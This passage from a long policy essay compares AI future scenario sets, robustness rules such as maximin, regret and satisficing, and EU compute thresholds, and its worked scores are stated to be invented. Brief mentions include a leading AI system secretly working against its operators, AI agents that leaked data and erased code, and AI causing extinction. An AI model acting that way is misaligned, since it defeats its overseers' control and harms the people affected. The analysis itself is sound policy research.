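| New paradigm | 60 | 34 |

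Respondents rated the likelihood of each condition separately, so the likelihoods need not add up to 100. Those for distribution add up to 153. Respondents thought a new paradigm was more likely than success with present methods, but expected it to have much less impact.

The researchers combined the conditions into pairs and averaged their ratings. Human-level AI had a likelihood rating of 51 and a competitive takeoff had 55, so the pair scored 53. This score is not the chance that both will happen, which would be about 28 percent if the ratings were probabilities and the two conditions were independent.

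An algorithm then grouped pairs with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a future for each of the four groups:

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, and progress is slow. Advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- *Accelerating Change*: blocs of countries compete, and large companies gain power over governments. Advanced AI arrives between 2042 and 2062.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general abilities emerge from many connected AI systems, also between 2042 and 2062.
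- *Emergence*: AI takes off fast in a secretive program in Asia, during an arms race and before 2042.

Convergence Analysis objects that these futures are only as good as the forecasts behind them, which is a serious weakness in a method for people who distrust forecasts. Respondents rated arrival in 20 to 40 years more likely than arrival within 20, whereas many forecasts now center on the 2030s. Another problem is that conditions can be grouped merely because they received similar ratings. The only fast takeoff in the set happens in Asia during an arms race, so planners cannot use the set to test a policy against a fast takeoff inside an American company.

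### The British and European sets

The Government Office for Science relied on expert judgment to choose futures, but did not ask which were likely. In its original 2023 exercise, it worked with more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

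For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the scenarios and added AI's effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty. The other five are capability, distribution, security, adoption and global cooperation. The table shows four of the six scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. A high distribution score means many developers compete and access is cheap.

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Cooperation |
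|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In these scenarios, the most capable AI appears only alongside the worst security, so if a policy fails in Take-Off, planners cannot easily tell whether the cause was rapid progress or the leading system secretly working against its operators. No scenario combines very capable AI with wide access. Users can also narrow the set. The British health department wanted to assume advanced AI, so it kept only the last three scenarios and dropped Open Frontier, the only one with very wide access.

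*The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress stays gradual, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. CFG based them on nine yes-or-no conditions, including whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether any developer leads by a year or more. It selected these nine from an initial 25. The nine conditions allow 512 combinations. CFG removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts.

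Excluding futures as irrelevant can bias the set. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these futures plausible but less useful to policymakers. Without them, a ban on open-weight models will look better than it should, because they are the futures in which it would do the least good.

The largest gap in both sets is a change of paradigm. The Government Office for Science treats the need for a new paradigm mainly as a reason human-level AI might come later than 2030. Its outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn adds that a new design less dependent on scale might then surprise institutions. None of CFG's nine conditions concerns the paradigm. CFG defines a powerful open-weight model as one trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations, so a dangerous model trained with fewer would not count.

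Kilian and colleagues include a new paradigm, but they put it in Balancing Act, the mildest of their futures, and place its results more than 40 years away. A more dangerous version would combine two conditions from their list, a new algorithm that brings rapid gains by using existing chips far more efficiently and a private individual who makes the breakthrough. The finished scenarios don't show these two together. A policy that relies on counting chips could pass all three sets and still fail if such a breakthrough came soon.

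### Objections to scenario sets

People can find a story more convincing as it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. In one of CFG's endings, a huge training run succeeds, rivals learn how it was done, an open-weight company releases a similar model, researchers break its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about a 33 percent chance. But a policy that fails because there are many developers will fail whichever company releases the model. Planners can therefore reduce the problem by testing policies against the conditions, such as short warning and many developers, and keeping the full stories for rehearsals.

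Scenario sets also become outdated quickly. The Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later. CFG spent eight months on its scenarios and had to revise them along the way, partly because Chinese companies had released competitive open-weight models. Its Plateau scenario correctly had coding agents in routine use by mid-2026, but wrongly had AI progress leveling off by late 2026. A plateau is still worth testing, since progress could slow later. As with the harbor town's tipping points, a condition usually stays relevant even if the date attached to it is wrong. Even so, Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing the set whenever agreed signposts show that circumstances have changed. The American scenarios from the 2000s continued to shape emergency planning long after the threats had changed.

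Another complaint is that neither the British office nor CFG says how likely its scenarios are, so a planner might spend as much on a remote danger as on a probable one. CFG considered giving likelihoods but wanted readers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that could lead to it. Mengesha and colleagues also leave their scenarios unweighted, but admit that this is not neutral. If three of four futures have few developers, a policy designed for few developers will pass three of four tests, whatever the real odds. But weighting the scenarios would require the forecasts that planners cannot agree on.

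The best reply is to look at the futures in which a policy fails, rather than count how many it passes. Planners can then ask how likely such a future would have to be for the failure to matter, as the harbor town did with its barrier.

### Four futures for testing AI policies

If planners rule out a cheap new method that stays with a few developers, six of the eight futures in the earlier example remain. They can reduce these to four. As long as training is expensive, a fast takeoff will probably leave few developers in the lead, because a rival three months behind could soon be too far behind to catch up. Planners can therefore drop the future that combines a fast takeoff, many developers and today's paradigm. The two remaining futures with a new paradigm differ only in speed, so planners can merge them by assuming the faster one, which is the harder case.

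| Future | Warning time | Parties to bind | What regulators can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff, few developers | Years | A handful of companies and their governments | Chips, training runs and test results |
| Gradual takeoff, many developers | Years in total, but only months before each new ability spreads | Companies in many countries, and anyone who downloads a model | Chip sales and published models, but little of how people use them |
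| Fast takeoff, few developers | Months or weeks | A handful of developers, perhaps only one | Chips, and whatever developers disclose about their unreleased systems |
| New paradigm that needs little computing | Possibly none | Unknown, perhaps including individuals | Few reliable signs before the first incidents |

Each future can expose a different weakness in a policy. A company's promise to withhold a dangerous model may be enough when there are few developers, but it achieves little if others release a similar one. A law that takes three years to pass may be soon enough for a gradual takeoff but too late for a fast one. A rule that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute could work in the first three futures but miss the dangerous system in the fourth.

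A set this small leaves out factors such as which country leads and whether AI systems do what their developers intend. Planners should vary these within each future if a policy depends on them. They should also add back the future with a fast takeoff and many developers if they think thieves could steal the leading model, because a stolen model could spread within days, however much it cost to train.

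## Scoring policies across many futures

Once planners have a set of futures, they can estimate how well each policy would do in each future and write the results in a table. They can then use the table to choose a policy in several sensible ways, which can favor different policies.

The example below tests four policies in the four futures of the previous section:

- *Licensing*: developers need a government license to train any model with more than a set amount of computing.
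- *Reaction*: the government waits until AI has caused serious harm, and then makes rules.
- *Escalation*: the government monitors AI closely under light rules, and prepares stricter measures that it can bring in quickly.
- *Cap*: the government strictly limits the computing anyone may use for training, starting now.

All the scores are invented. They run from 0 to 100, and a policy scores higher the more harm it prevents and the less it costs.

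| Policy | Gradual takeoff, few developers | Gradual takeoff, many developers | Fast takeoff, few developers | Cheap new paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 90 | 70 | 65 | 20 |
| Reaction | 85 | 80 | 5 | 40 |
| Escalation | 70 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Cap | 45 | 40 | 80 | 35 |

Licensing works only while dangerous models need a lot of computing, so it does badly under a new paradigm that needs little. Reaction imposes little burden and suits a gradual takeoff, in which people can learn from small harms. In a fast takeoff, the first serious harm may come too late for anyone to respond. The cap gives up many of AI's benefits, which is worthwhile only if takeoff is fast. Escalation scores best only under the new paradigm, where every policy does poorly. Since each policy is the best in one future, planners cannot reject any of them as worse in every future.

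### Four ways to rank the policies

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares the measures that planners commonly use. In the formulas below, $u_{ij}$ is the score of policy $i$ in future $j$, and $n$ is the number of futures.

The simplest measure is the average score, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j u_{ij}$. It equals the expected value when every future is equally likely.

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in 1950, picks the policy whose worst score, $\min_j u_{ij}$, is highest.

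Leonard Savage proposed a rule based on regret a year later. The regret of policy $i$ in future $j$ is $r_{ij} = \max_k u_{kj} - u_{ij}$, the gap between its score and the best score any policy gets in that future. In a fast takeoff, for example, reaction scores 5 and the cap scores 80, so the regret of reaction is 75. The minimax regret rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, $\max_j r_{ij}$.

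Satisficing goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Planners set a threshold $b$, count the futures in which each policy reaches it ($u_{ij} \ge b$), and prefer the policy with the highest count.

| Policy | Average | Worst score | Largest regret | Futures with 50 or more | Futures with 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 61.25 | 20 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaction | 52.5 | 5 | 75 | 2 | 2 |
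| Escalation | 58.75 | 50 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Cap | 50 | 35 | 45 | 1 | 1 |

Licensing has the highest average score. Escalation has the highest worst-case score and the smallest maximum regret, and it is the only policy that scores at least 50 in every future. If the planners raise that threshold to 60, licensing does best by that measure.

The rules disagree partly because the average uses every score in the table, while maximin uses only each policy's lowest score. A policy that scored 51 in every future would beat escalation under maximin, although it would score 19, 9 and 4 points lower than escalation in three futures and only 1 point higher in the fourth.

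The results of satisficing depend heavily on the bar, so planners should set it before they see the scores and base it on something people need. The harbor town's 1-in-1,000 chance of flooding was such a bar. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) describes another from a study of Boston's reservoirs, where the goal was at least a 95 percent chance of meeting the city's demand for water in any year. An acceptable level of harm from AI is much harder to name, and people who prefer licensing would have a reason to argue for a bar of 60.

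Some researchers define robustness as a compromise between average and worst-case performance. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines it as giving up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. By that definition, escalation is more robust than licensing, because it scores 2.5 points lower on average but its worst score is 30 points higher.

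*How robust is a robust policy?* compares five measures of robustness in a study of European energy policy and recommends using more than one. This is good advice, because planners can see what they would be giving up when the measures disagree, though they still have to decide whether the sacrifice is worthwhile.

### Changing the odds or the list of options

Planners can work out how likely a future would have to be to change the choice, as the harbor town did with its barrier. Suppose the cheap new paradigm has probability $p$ and the other three futures are equally likely. The expected score of licensing is then $75 - 55p$, and that of escalation is about $61.7 - 11.7p$. Escalation scores higher when $p$ is above about 31 percent. Officials who disagree about $p$ need to settle the question only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold. If one believes 5 percent and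 another believes 25 percent, both should choose licensing.

Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change which policy wins. Suppose somebody proposes a fifth policy, which regulates published open-weight models and ignores everything else. It scores 20, 95, 10 and 10 in the four futures, in the table's order. Its average is only 33.75, and it wins under none of the four rules. But it raises the best score in a gradual takeoff with many developers from 80 to 95, which adds 15 points to every other policy's regret in that future. Escalation's largest regret rises from 25 to 35, while licensing's stays at 30. Licensing now wins under the regret rule, although neither policy's scores have changed.

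Under some scoring rules, adding a policy to the list can change how the others compare. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) likens this to a spoiler candidate in an election. Suppose the members of a committee each hold a different view of the odds, and 60 percent favor a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies while 40 percent favor a tax alone. The mix wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the mix, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins. This would not happen if members could vote for every option they found acceptable. Satisficing with a fixed bar works like that kind of vote, so adding or removing an option never changes how the others compare.

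This matters because the list of options is partly arbitrary. Anyone can split one policy into many slightly different versions, and an interested party could add a useless option, or spoiler, to change the result. RAND's 2003 study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* defended regret by arguing that people want policies that will not look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give much more weight to avoiding spoilers. Their argument is stronger for public rules that rival companies and governments will try to influence.

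### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around 2000. They designed it mainly to improve the policies on the list, and only then to help people choose among them. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the procedure:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the policies to consider and the uncertainties that might matter.
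2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record how a policy does in each run.
3. They search the results for the conditions that distinguish the runs in which the policy fails.
4. Decision-makers amend the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again. When they run out of useful amendments, they weigh the trade-offs that remain.

In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. The plan aimed to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. The agency counted the plan as failing in a future if the total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

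The plan failed only when three of the model's six uncertainties turned out badly together: at least 10 percent less rain, at least 3 percent less rainwater reaching the aquifers, and larger than expected effects of climate change on imported water. The analysts then tested the same plan with a check every five years on the gap between projected supply and demand, and corrective action if the gap passed a set limit. This version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose to add more recycling and more storage of surplus water as well, which reduced the number to 25.

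Most of the improvement therefore came from committing to check and respond. The analysis assumed that managers would act whenever the gap passed the limit, but real managers may not.

Failures are harder to describe when many uncertainties interact. Helgeson explains in detail a study of water supply along California's southern coast, in which analysts compared 24 strategies by running a model at 500 combinations of its 16 uncertain inputs. An algorithm then searched for regions, each defined by ranges of a few inputs, that contained many of the main strategy's failures and few of its successes. It found two regions that used only three of the inputs. The strategy supplied too little water in the region called "Rapid Growth" and led to spending on water nobody needed in the one called "Soft Landing".

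These descriptions are easy to remember but approximate. A quarter of the failures occurred outside the two regions, and the strategy succeeded in 39 percent of the runs inside "Rapid Growth". Greater accuracy would require more regions or more inputs, which would be harder for decision-makers to understand.

In the AI example, planners can see without an algorithm that licensing fails under a cheap new paradigm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adding an incident reporting system and a prepared emergency response to licensing raises its score under the new paradigm from 20 to 45 but lowers its score by 5 points in each of the other futures. The amended policy scores 85, 65, 60 and 45. Its average of 63.75 and largest regret of 20 are both better than those of any original policy.

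Escalation is still the only policy that scores at least 50 in every future, so it still has the best worst-case score. The amended license scores 15, 5 and 5 points higher than escalation in three futures and 5 points lower under the new paradigm. If the other three futures are equally likely, escalation has the higher expected score only when the chance of the new paradigm is above 62.5 percent, up from 31 percent before the amendment. Few people are likely to be that confident of a new paradigm, so the amendment makes the dispute about the odds much less important. The decision-makers still have to judge whether guaranteeing a score of 50 is worth the lower scores in the other three futures.

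A single score can also conceal disagreements about values. *Many objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (2015) notes that a scoring formula fixed in advance often fails to capture what different decision-makers want. Analysts can keep the objectives separate instead. Helgeson describes a study of four linked reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River, which produce electricity, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. For each purpose, the researchers judged each way of operating the reservoirs by its tenth-worst result out of 1,000 simulations. They kept every option that no other option beat on all three. Slightly different definitions of the objectives produced a noticeably different list. AI planners could likewise score public safety, economic benefit and the concentration of power separately, and leave elected officials to weigh them.

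Critics can object that the procedure favors the policy it starts from. It searches for conditions that affect that policy and may miss those that would help or harm its rivals. Helgeson's reply is to repeat the analysis starting from a different policy. This takes more work and produces several pictures of the same problem, and the decision-makers may never settle on one. But a search that started only from the policies of today's AI companies would probably focus on the dangers those companies already test for.

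### A climate policy tested in 100 models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied the regret rule to a much larger table. They combined five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming, which gave 100 versions of how the world might work. For each version, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would produce the highest expected welfare. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 versions.

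The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80 percent of the paths reach zero later, and 30 percent only after 2100. With the 2050 path, warming peaks at 2.2°C on average, and between 1.8 and 2.6°C depending on the version of the world. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and world, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C.

The regret rule favored early cuts because emitting too much carbon caused more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets came from worlds in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists still disagree about whether it does.

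The researchers also designed a path that maximized average welfare, treating all 100 versions as equally likely. It reached zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the regret-based path. This gap appears to show how much the choice of rule can matter, and Rennels and colleagues present it as a warning against averaging models. But when they ranked the original 100 paths by average regret, the path with the lowest score again reached zero in 2050.

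That second result complicates the comparison, because average regret always ranks policies in the same order as average score. This is because the best score in each future is the same for every policy. In the AI example, the best scores average 75, so the average regret is 75 − 61.25 = 13.75 for licensing and 75 − 58.75 = 16.25 for escalation. Equal weights therefore led to a zero-emissions date of 2050 when the researchers picked from their list, and to one nearly thirty years later when they designed a new path. At least some of the gap must come from which paths were on the list, not from the choice between averages and regret.

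The study also doesn't test an adaptive plan, because its policies never change as people learn more. It covers the cost of cutting emissions in much less detail than the damage. Even so, climate researchers have published models that turn emissions into temperatures and temperatures into losses, while AI planners have to rely much more on judgment to fill in the table.

### Expected value or a good enough result

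In work on climate change that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, the philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence does not determine the odds. He still advises policymakers to use their best estimates, maximize expected value and do their "best with probabilities and values", because he considers the theory of expected value very well founded.

Critics reply that a policy based on the best guess may do very badly under other odds that the evidence does not rule out. Suppose an official guesses that the cheap new paradigm has a 20 percent chance. Licensing then has an expected score of 64, against 59 for escalation. If the right figure were 60 percent, licensing would drop to 42 and escalation to 55. Choosing licensing over escalation would therefore gain the official 5 points if the guess was right and lose 13 if the right figure was 60 percent.

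But an official who can say how likely each of these figures is should combine them. Someone who finds a 10 percent chance and a 30 percent chance equally plausible should act as if the chance were 20 percent. Savage made this objection to assigning probabilities to probabilities, and it means that doubt about a probability does not by itself justify a more cautious choice. The critics need a stronger claim, that the evidence is sometimes too thin or ambiguous to support any single number. Several philosophers hold this view and represent the beliefs of someone with such evidence as a set of probabilities.

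In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) go further and propose robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice in these conditions. A decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In the AI example, escalation never scores below 50, so its expected score is at least 50 whatever the odds. If the other futures are equally likely, the expected score of licensing drops below 50 once the chance of the new paradigm passes about 45 percent.

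*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* offers a way to accept both positions. The right decision may be the one that maximizes expected value, but calculating expected value may be a poor way to find it. A full probability model of a deeply uncertain problem would be extremely expensive to build, and reputable consultants often refuse to do it. A complicated model can also fit a small amount of data too closely and predict worse than a simple rule.

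If robust methods are practical shortcuts, people should be able to check whether they lead to good results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet do this for long-term policy, because the methods are recent and the decisions they inform will play out over decades or longer. Existing studies look at how decision-makers use and perceive the methods today. Plenty of evidence shows that traditional forecasts fail under deep uncertainty, but it does not establish that Robust Decision Making does better than other alternatives.

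Scoring policies across many futures has produced at least one useful correction on a short-term question. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law that backed private insurance against terrorism. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the two most important were the chance of an attack causing more than 40 billion dollars in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any share above zero would have reversed the official conclusion. Congress renewed the law. A probability analysis could have included that share, but the agencies had no way to estimate it, so they set it to zero.

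Robustness may be most useful when a system has a breaking point that nobody can locate. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) simulated a lake that can absorb pollution up to an unknown level, beyond which it can fill with algae, perhaps permanently. They compared expected value, the precautionary principle and three versions of robustness: giving up some expected performance to depend less on the assumptions, performing acceptably across many futures, and keeping options open. All three versions picked similar strategies. The results suggested that robust strategies may be preferable to the optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough policies to choose from.

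AI may have similar thresholds, such as the level of ability at which a model could help an amateur build a weapon. The agreement among the three versions is encouraging, but it comes from a simple model of one lake. In the AI example, raising the bar from 50 to 60 changed which policy won.

Broome's advice is hard to improve on for a single investor with settled beliefs, but it helps less when governments and companies disagree about the odds. They may still agree on which results would be unacceptable.

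### Hidden probabilities

Mengesha and colleagues admit that leaving futures unweighted is not neutral. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds amounts to treating them all as equally likely, with a success worth 1 and a failure worth 0. Mogensen and Thorstad examine the objection that this approach implicitly relies on probabilities.

Suppose the planners in the AI example divide the cheap new paradigm into two futures, one in which an individual discovers it and one in which a small company does. Each policy scores the same in both. With five futures instead of four, licensing averages 53 and escalation 57. Escalation now has the best average, even though the planners have learned nothing about the world and have only described one possibility in more detail.

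Maximin and minimax regret do not have this problem, since repeating a column cannot change a policy's worst score or largest regret. But they are very sensitive to which futures are in the set. If the planners leave out the new paradigm, as the British and European scenario sets largely did, licensing's worst score rises from 20 to 65, its largest regret falls from 30 to 15, and it wins under both rules. Leaving out a future has the same effect on the ranking as giving it a probability of zero, but any future in the set can decide the result, however unlikely it is.

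Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply for analysts who test policies against many sets of odds instead of many futures. Probabilities are weights on possibilities, exactly one of which is true. If the evidence supports no single set of odds, none of the sets is the true one, so weights on them are not probabilities. They are unsure how convincing this is. Specialists in deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct answer. The reply also fails for weights on futures, because exactly one future will happen.

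Robust Decision Making can avoid much of the problem because it does not have to end by counting futures. In the AI example, the 31 percent threshold stays the same if planners split the new paradigm into two futures, as long as they compare it with the combined chance of both. People still have to judge whether the real chance is above or below 31 percent, but they do so openly, about one question, and after they know why it matters.

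### Extinction and the worst case

Human extinction is especially hard to handle with rules that focus on the worst case. Suppose planners add a fifth future in which AI wipes out humanity under every policy except the cap. They score extinction at −1,000 and the cap at 35. Maximin and minimax regret now both select the cap. They would do so even if this future had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, and even if the cap did far more damage in every other future.

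Maximin can also leave planners with no answer. If someone imagines a sixth future in which the cap drives research into a secret military program that ends in extinction, every policy may have a worst score of −1,000, in which case maximin cannot choose between them.

Expected value does better here because it takes account of how likely extinction is. If the original four futures are equally likely, the cap has the highest expected score only when the probability of extinction is above about 1.1 percent. Experts could at least discuss whether the risk is above or below that. But the threshold depends on the score planners give extinction. If the score is −1 million, the threshold falls to about 1 in 89,000. No one can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 50,000 from one of 1 in 500,000, so very large losses can dominate expected value too.

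A fixed bar limits the influence of any single future. With a bar of 50, escalation succeeds in four of the first five futures and the cap in only one. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed bar also suits catastrophes better than regret does. If no policy could prevent a runaway greenhouse effect from making the planet uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret, even though the outcome would be a catastrophe.

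But if planners only count how often a policy clears a single bar, extinction counts as one failure, no worse than the cap's score of 45 in a gradual takeoff. Planners can deal with this by setting two bars. They first reject policies that allow extinction in any future they consider plausible enough to plan for, then compare the rest by how often each gives acceptable results. Deciding which futures are plausible enough still requires a rough judgment of probability, which planners should make before they know which policy it would favor.

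They can also look for a better policy. In the example, the cap was the only protection against extinction, but it had large downsides when takeoff was gradual. A government could turn the cap into an if-then commitment, preparing it in advance and imposing it only when the danger appeared close. This would keep most of the protection with much smaller downsides if the signs of danger came early enough.

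## Which AI safety policies hold up

Real AI policies have no scores like the invented ones in the last section, but planners can still ask how each policy is supposed to prevent harm and whether it would work that way in each of the four futures: a gradual takeoff with few developers, a gradual takeoff with many, a fast takeoff with few, and a new paradigm that needs little computing.

### Policies that depend on timing

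Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some investments should be useful whenever it arrives: technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. Because these build institutions and don't depend on a particular technical design, they should also remain useful if the technical paradigm changes. Other strategies depend on timing. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to job losses makes sense only if it is not.

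People who argue for planning around short timelines usually compare two mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring, all of which are useful anyway.

The case against preparation is that it has drawbacks too. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot go to present ones. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over start-ups, discourage open models and hold back defensive uses of AI. People easily overlook these drawbacks because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Comparing mistakes can also justify almost any expense. By that reasoning, it would be worth spending 100 units to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing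 100 million, and somebody can always imagine a larger loss.

The arguments for and against early action are mostly about different policies. The argument for it is based on what testers and monitoring cost, and the argument against it on the burdens of premature regulation. A government can accept both by building its capacity as if timelines were short and being slower to impose burdensome rules. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that security policy assume the shorter plausible timelines, that support for research stay steady, and that help for displaced workers follow observed effects on jobs. Work on that help still needs to start early, because unemployment insurance and retraining programs take years to set up.

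Calling these policies "robust" is slightly generous, though. Some company leaders forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and the RAND researchers concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready by then.

### Expertise in government and incident reporting

Officials who can test AI models themselves do not have to rely on developers' claims, and some evidence suggests this matters. Sarma and colleagues report that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than developers publish. The version of a model that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard in 2025 was specially tuned and differed considerably from the one it released. Independent testing therefore gives officials better information, but they may not make better decisions with it.

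The European Commission has strong powers over AI developers but few staff to enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size might keep up with a handful of developers, but not with hundreds of modified open models.

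In a fast takeoff, a laboratory may be using the most dangerous system before any outside tester can examine it. Officials' expertise helps in that case only if they have access to unreleased models. If AI development shifts to a new paradigm, existing tests may be useless. Officials could write new ones, but only if they knew which developers to test.

Incident reporting turns small harms into warnings, and there are many small harms to report. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) lists AI agents that leaked sensitive information, erased companies' code and disrupted commercial platforms. Regulators have begun to follow up on more serious events. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

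Incident reporting helps only if there is time between the small harm and the large one, so it suits a gradual takeoff and does little in a fast one. It could be unusually valuable if a cheap new paradigm emerges, because the first incidents may be the first sign that the technology exists. But a law that requires only known AI developers to report would miss those incidents, so hospitals, banks and power companies would also need to report suspicious events, whether or not they knew an AI system was the cause.

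### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act was originally meant to regulate AI systems according to their uses. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models because ChatGPT was released during the negotiations. They chose to identify the riskiest models by the amount of computing used in training, which CERRE considers a significant departure from technology-neutral law.

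The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it places additional duties on the model's developer. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order, but California's law on frontier AI uses the same threshold.

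The main advantage of a compute threshold is early notice, which could be very valuable in a fast takeoff. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that developers notify regulators when they commit the resources for a training run.

The difficulty is that training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, for several reasons.

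**Reasoning at run time.** Extra computing per answer, spent on longer reasoning or on choosing the best of many attempts, can partly replace training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that might require 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers immediately, but only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, in a model that uses much more computing at run time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reported that many of these techniques stopped helping after a certain point, however much computing the user added.

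**Distillation.** Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that the small model keeps much of the large one's performance without needing a large training run of its own. It may also run on privately owned hardware, where cloud companies can't see it.

If better training methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. DeepSeek's low-cost system of January 2025 showed that such efficiency gains can come from outside the leading companies.

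Companies can improve an existing model with extra training, or connect it to tools and a memory. The EU's AI Office proposed treating a company that modifies a model as the provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ computing operations. The office knew of no modification that large, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A modification below that threshold would not count, even if it added a dangerous ability.

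Meanwhile, the threshold covers more and more ordinary models. The amount of computing used in training grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Kolt and colleagues. At that rate, the leading models use ten times as much after 17 to 20 months, so a threshold set just below them soon covers models that are far behind. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months.

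Regulators therefore cannot fix the problem by changing the threshold. A higher threshold spares ordinary models but misses more of the small, capable ones, while a lower one requires regulators to supervise many harmless models.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a rule with two thresholds: 10²⁶ operations for all models, and perhaps 10²⁴ for models with further training that lets them benefit from more computing at run time. This would cover Ansari's example, but regulators would have to define that further training precisely, and the rule would apply to many more developers. Counting run-time computing directly looks even harder. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that the benefit of run-time computing varies with the task and the model, that several organizations may run the same agent without knowing about each other, and that an agent may retrieve information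 that took someone else a lot of computing to produce.

Ansari would shift attention to how people run models, and rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict this. The technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a state with advanced capabilities. The ratings apply to models hosted by large commercial providers. They are mostly one person's judgment, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

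### How the EU threshold has been updated

The AI Act lets the European Commission revise its 10²⁵ threshold by delegated act, without a new law. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission calls this an initial threshold and expects the set of models covered to change as technology advances and society adapts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model has an equivalent impact.

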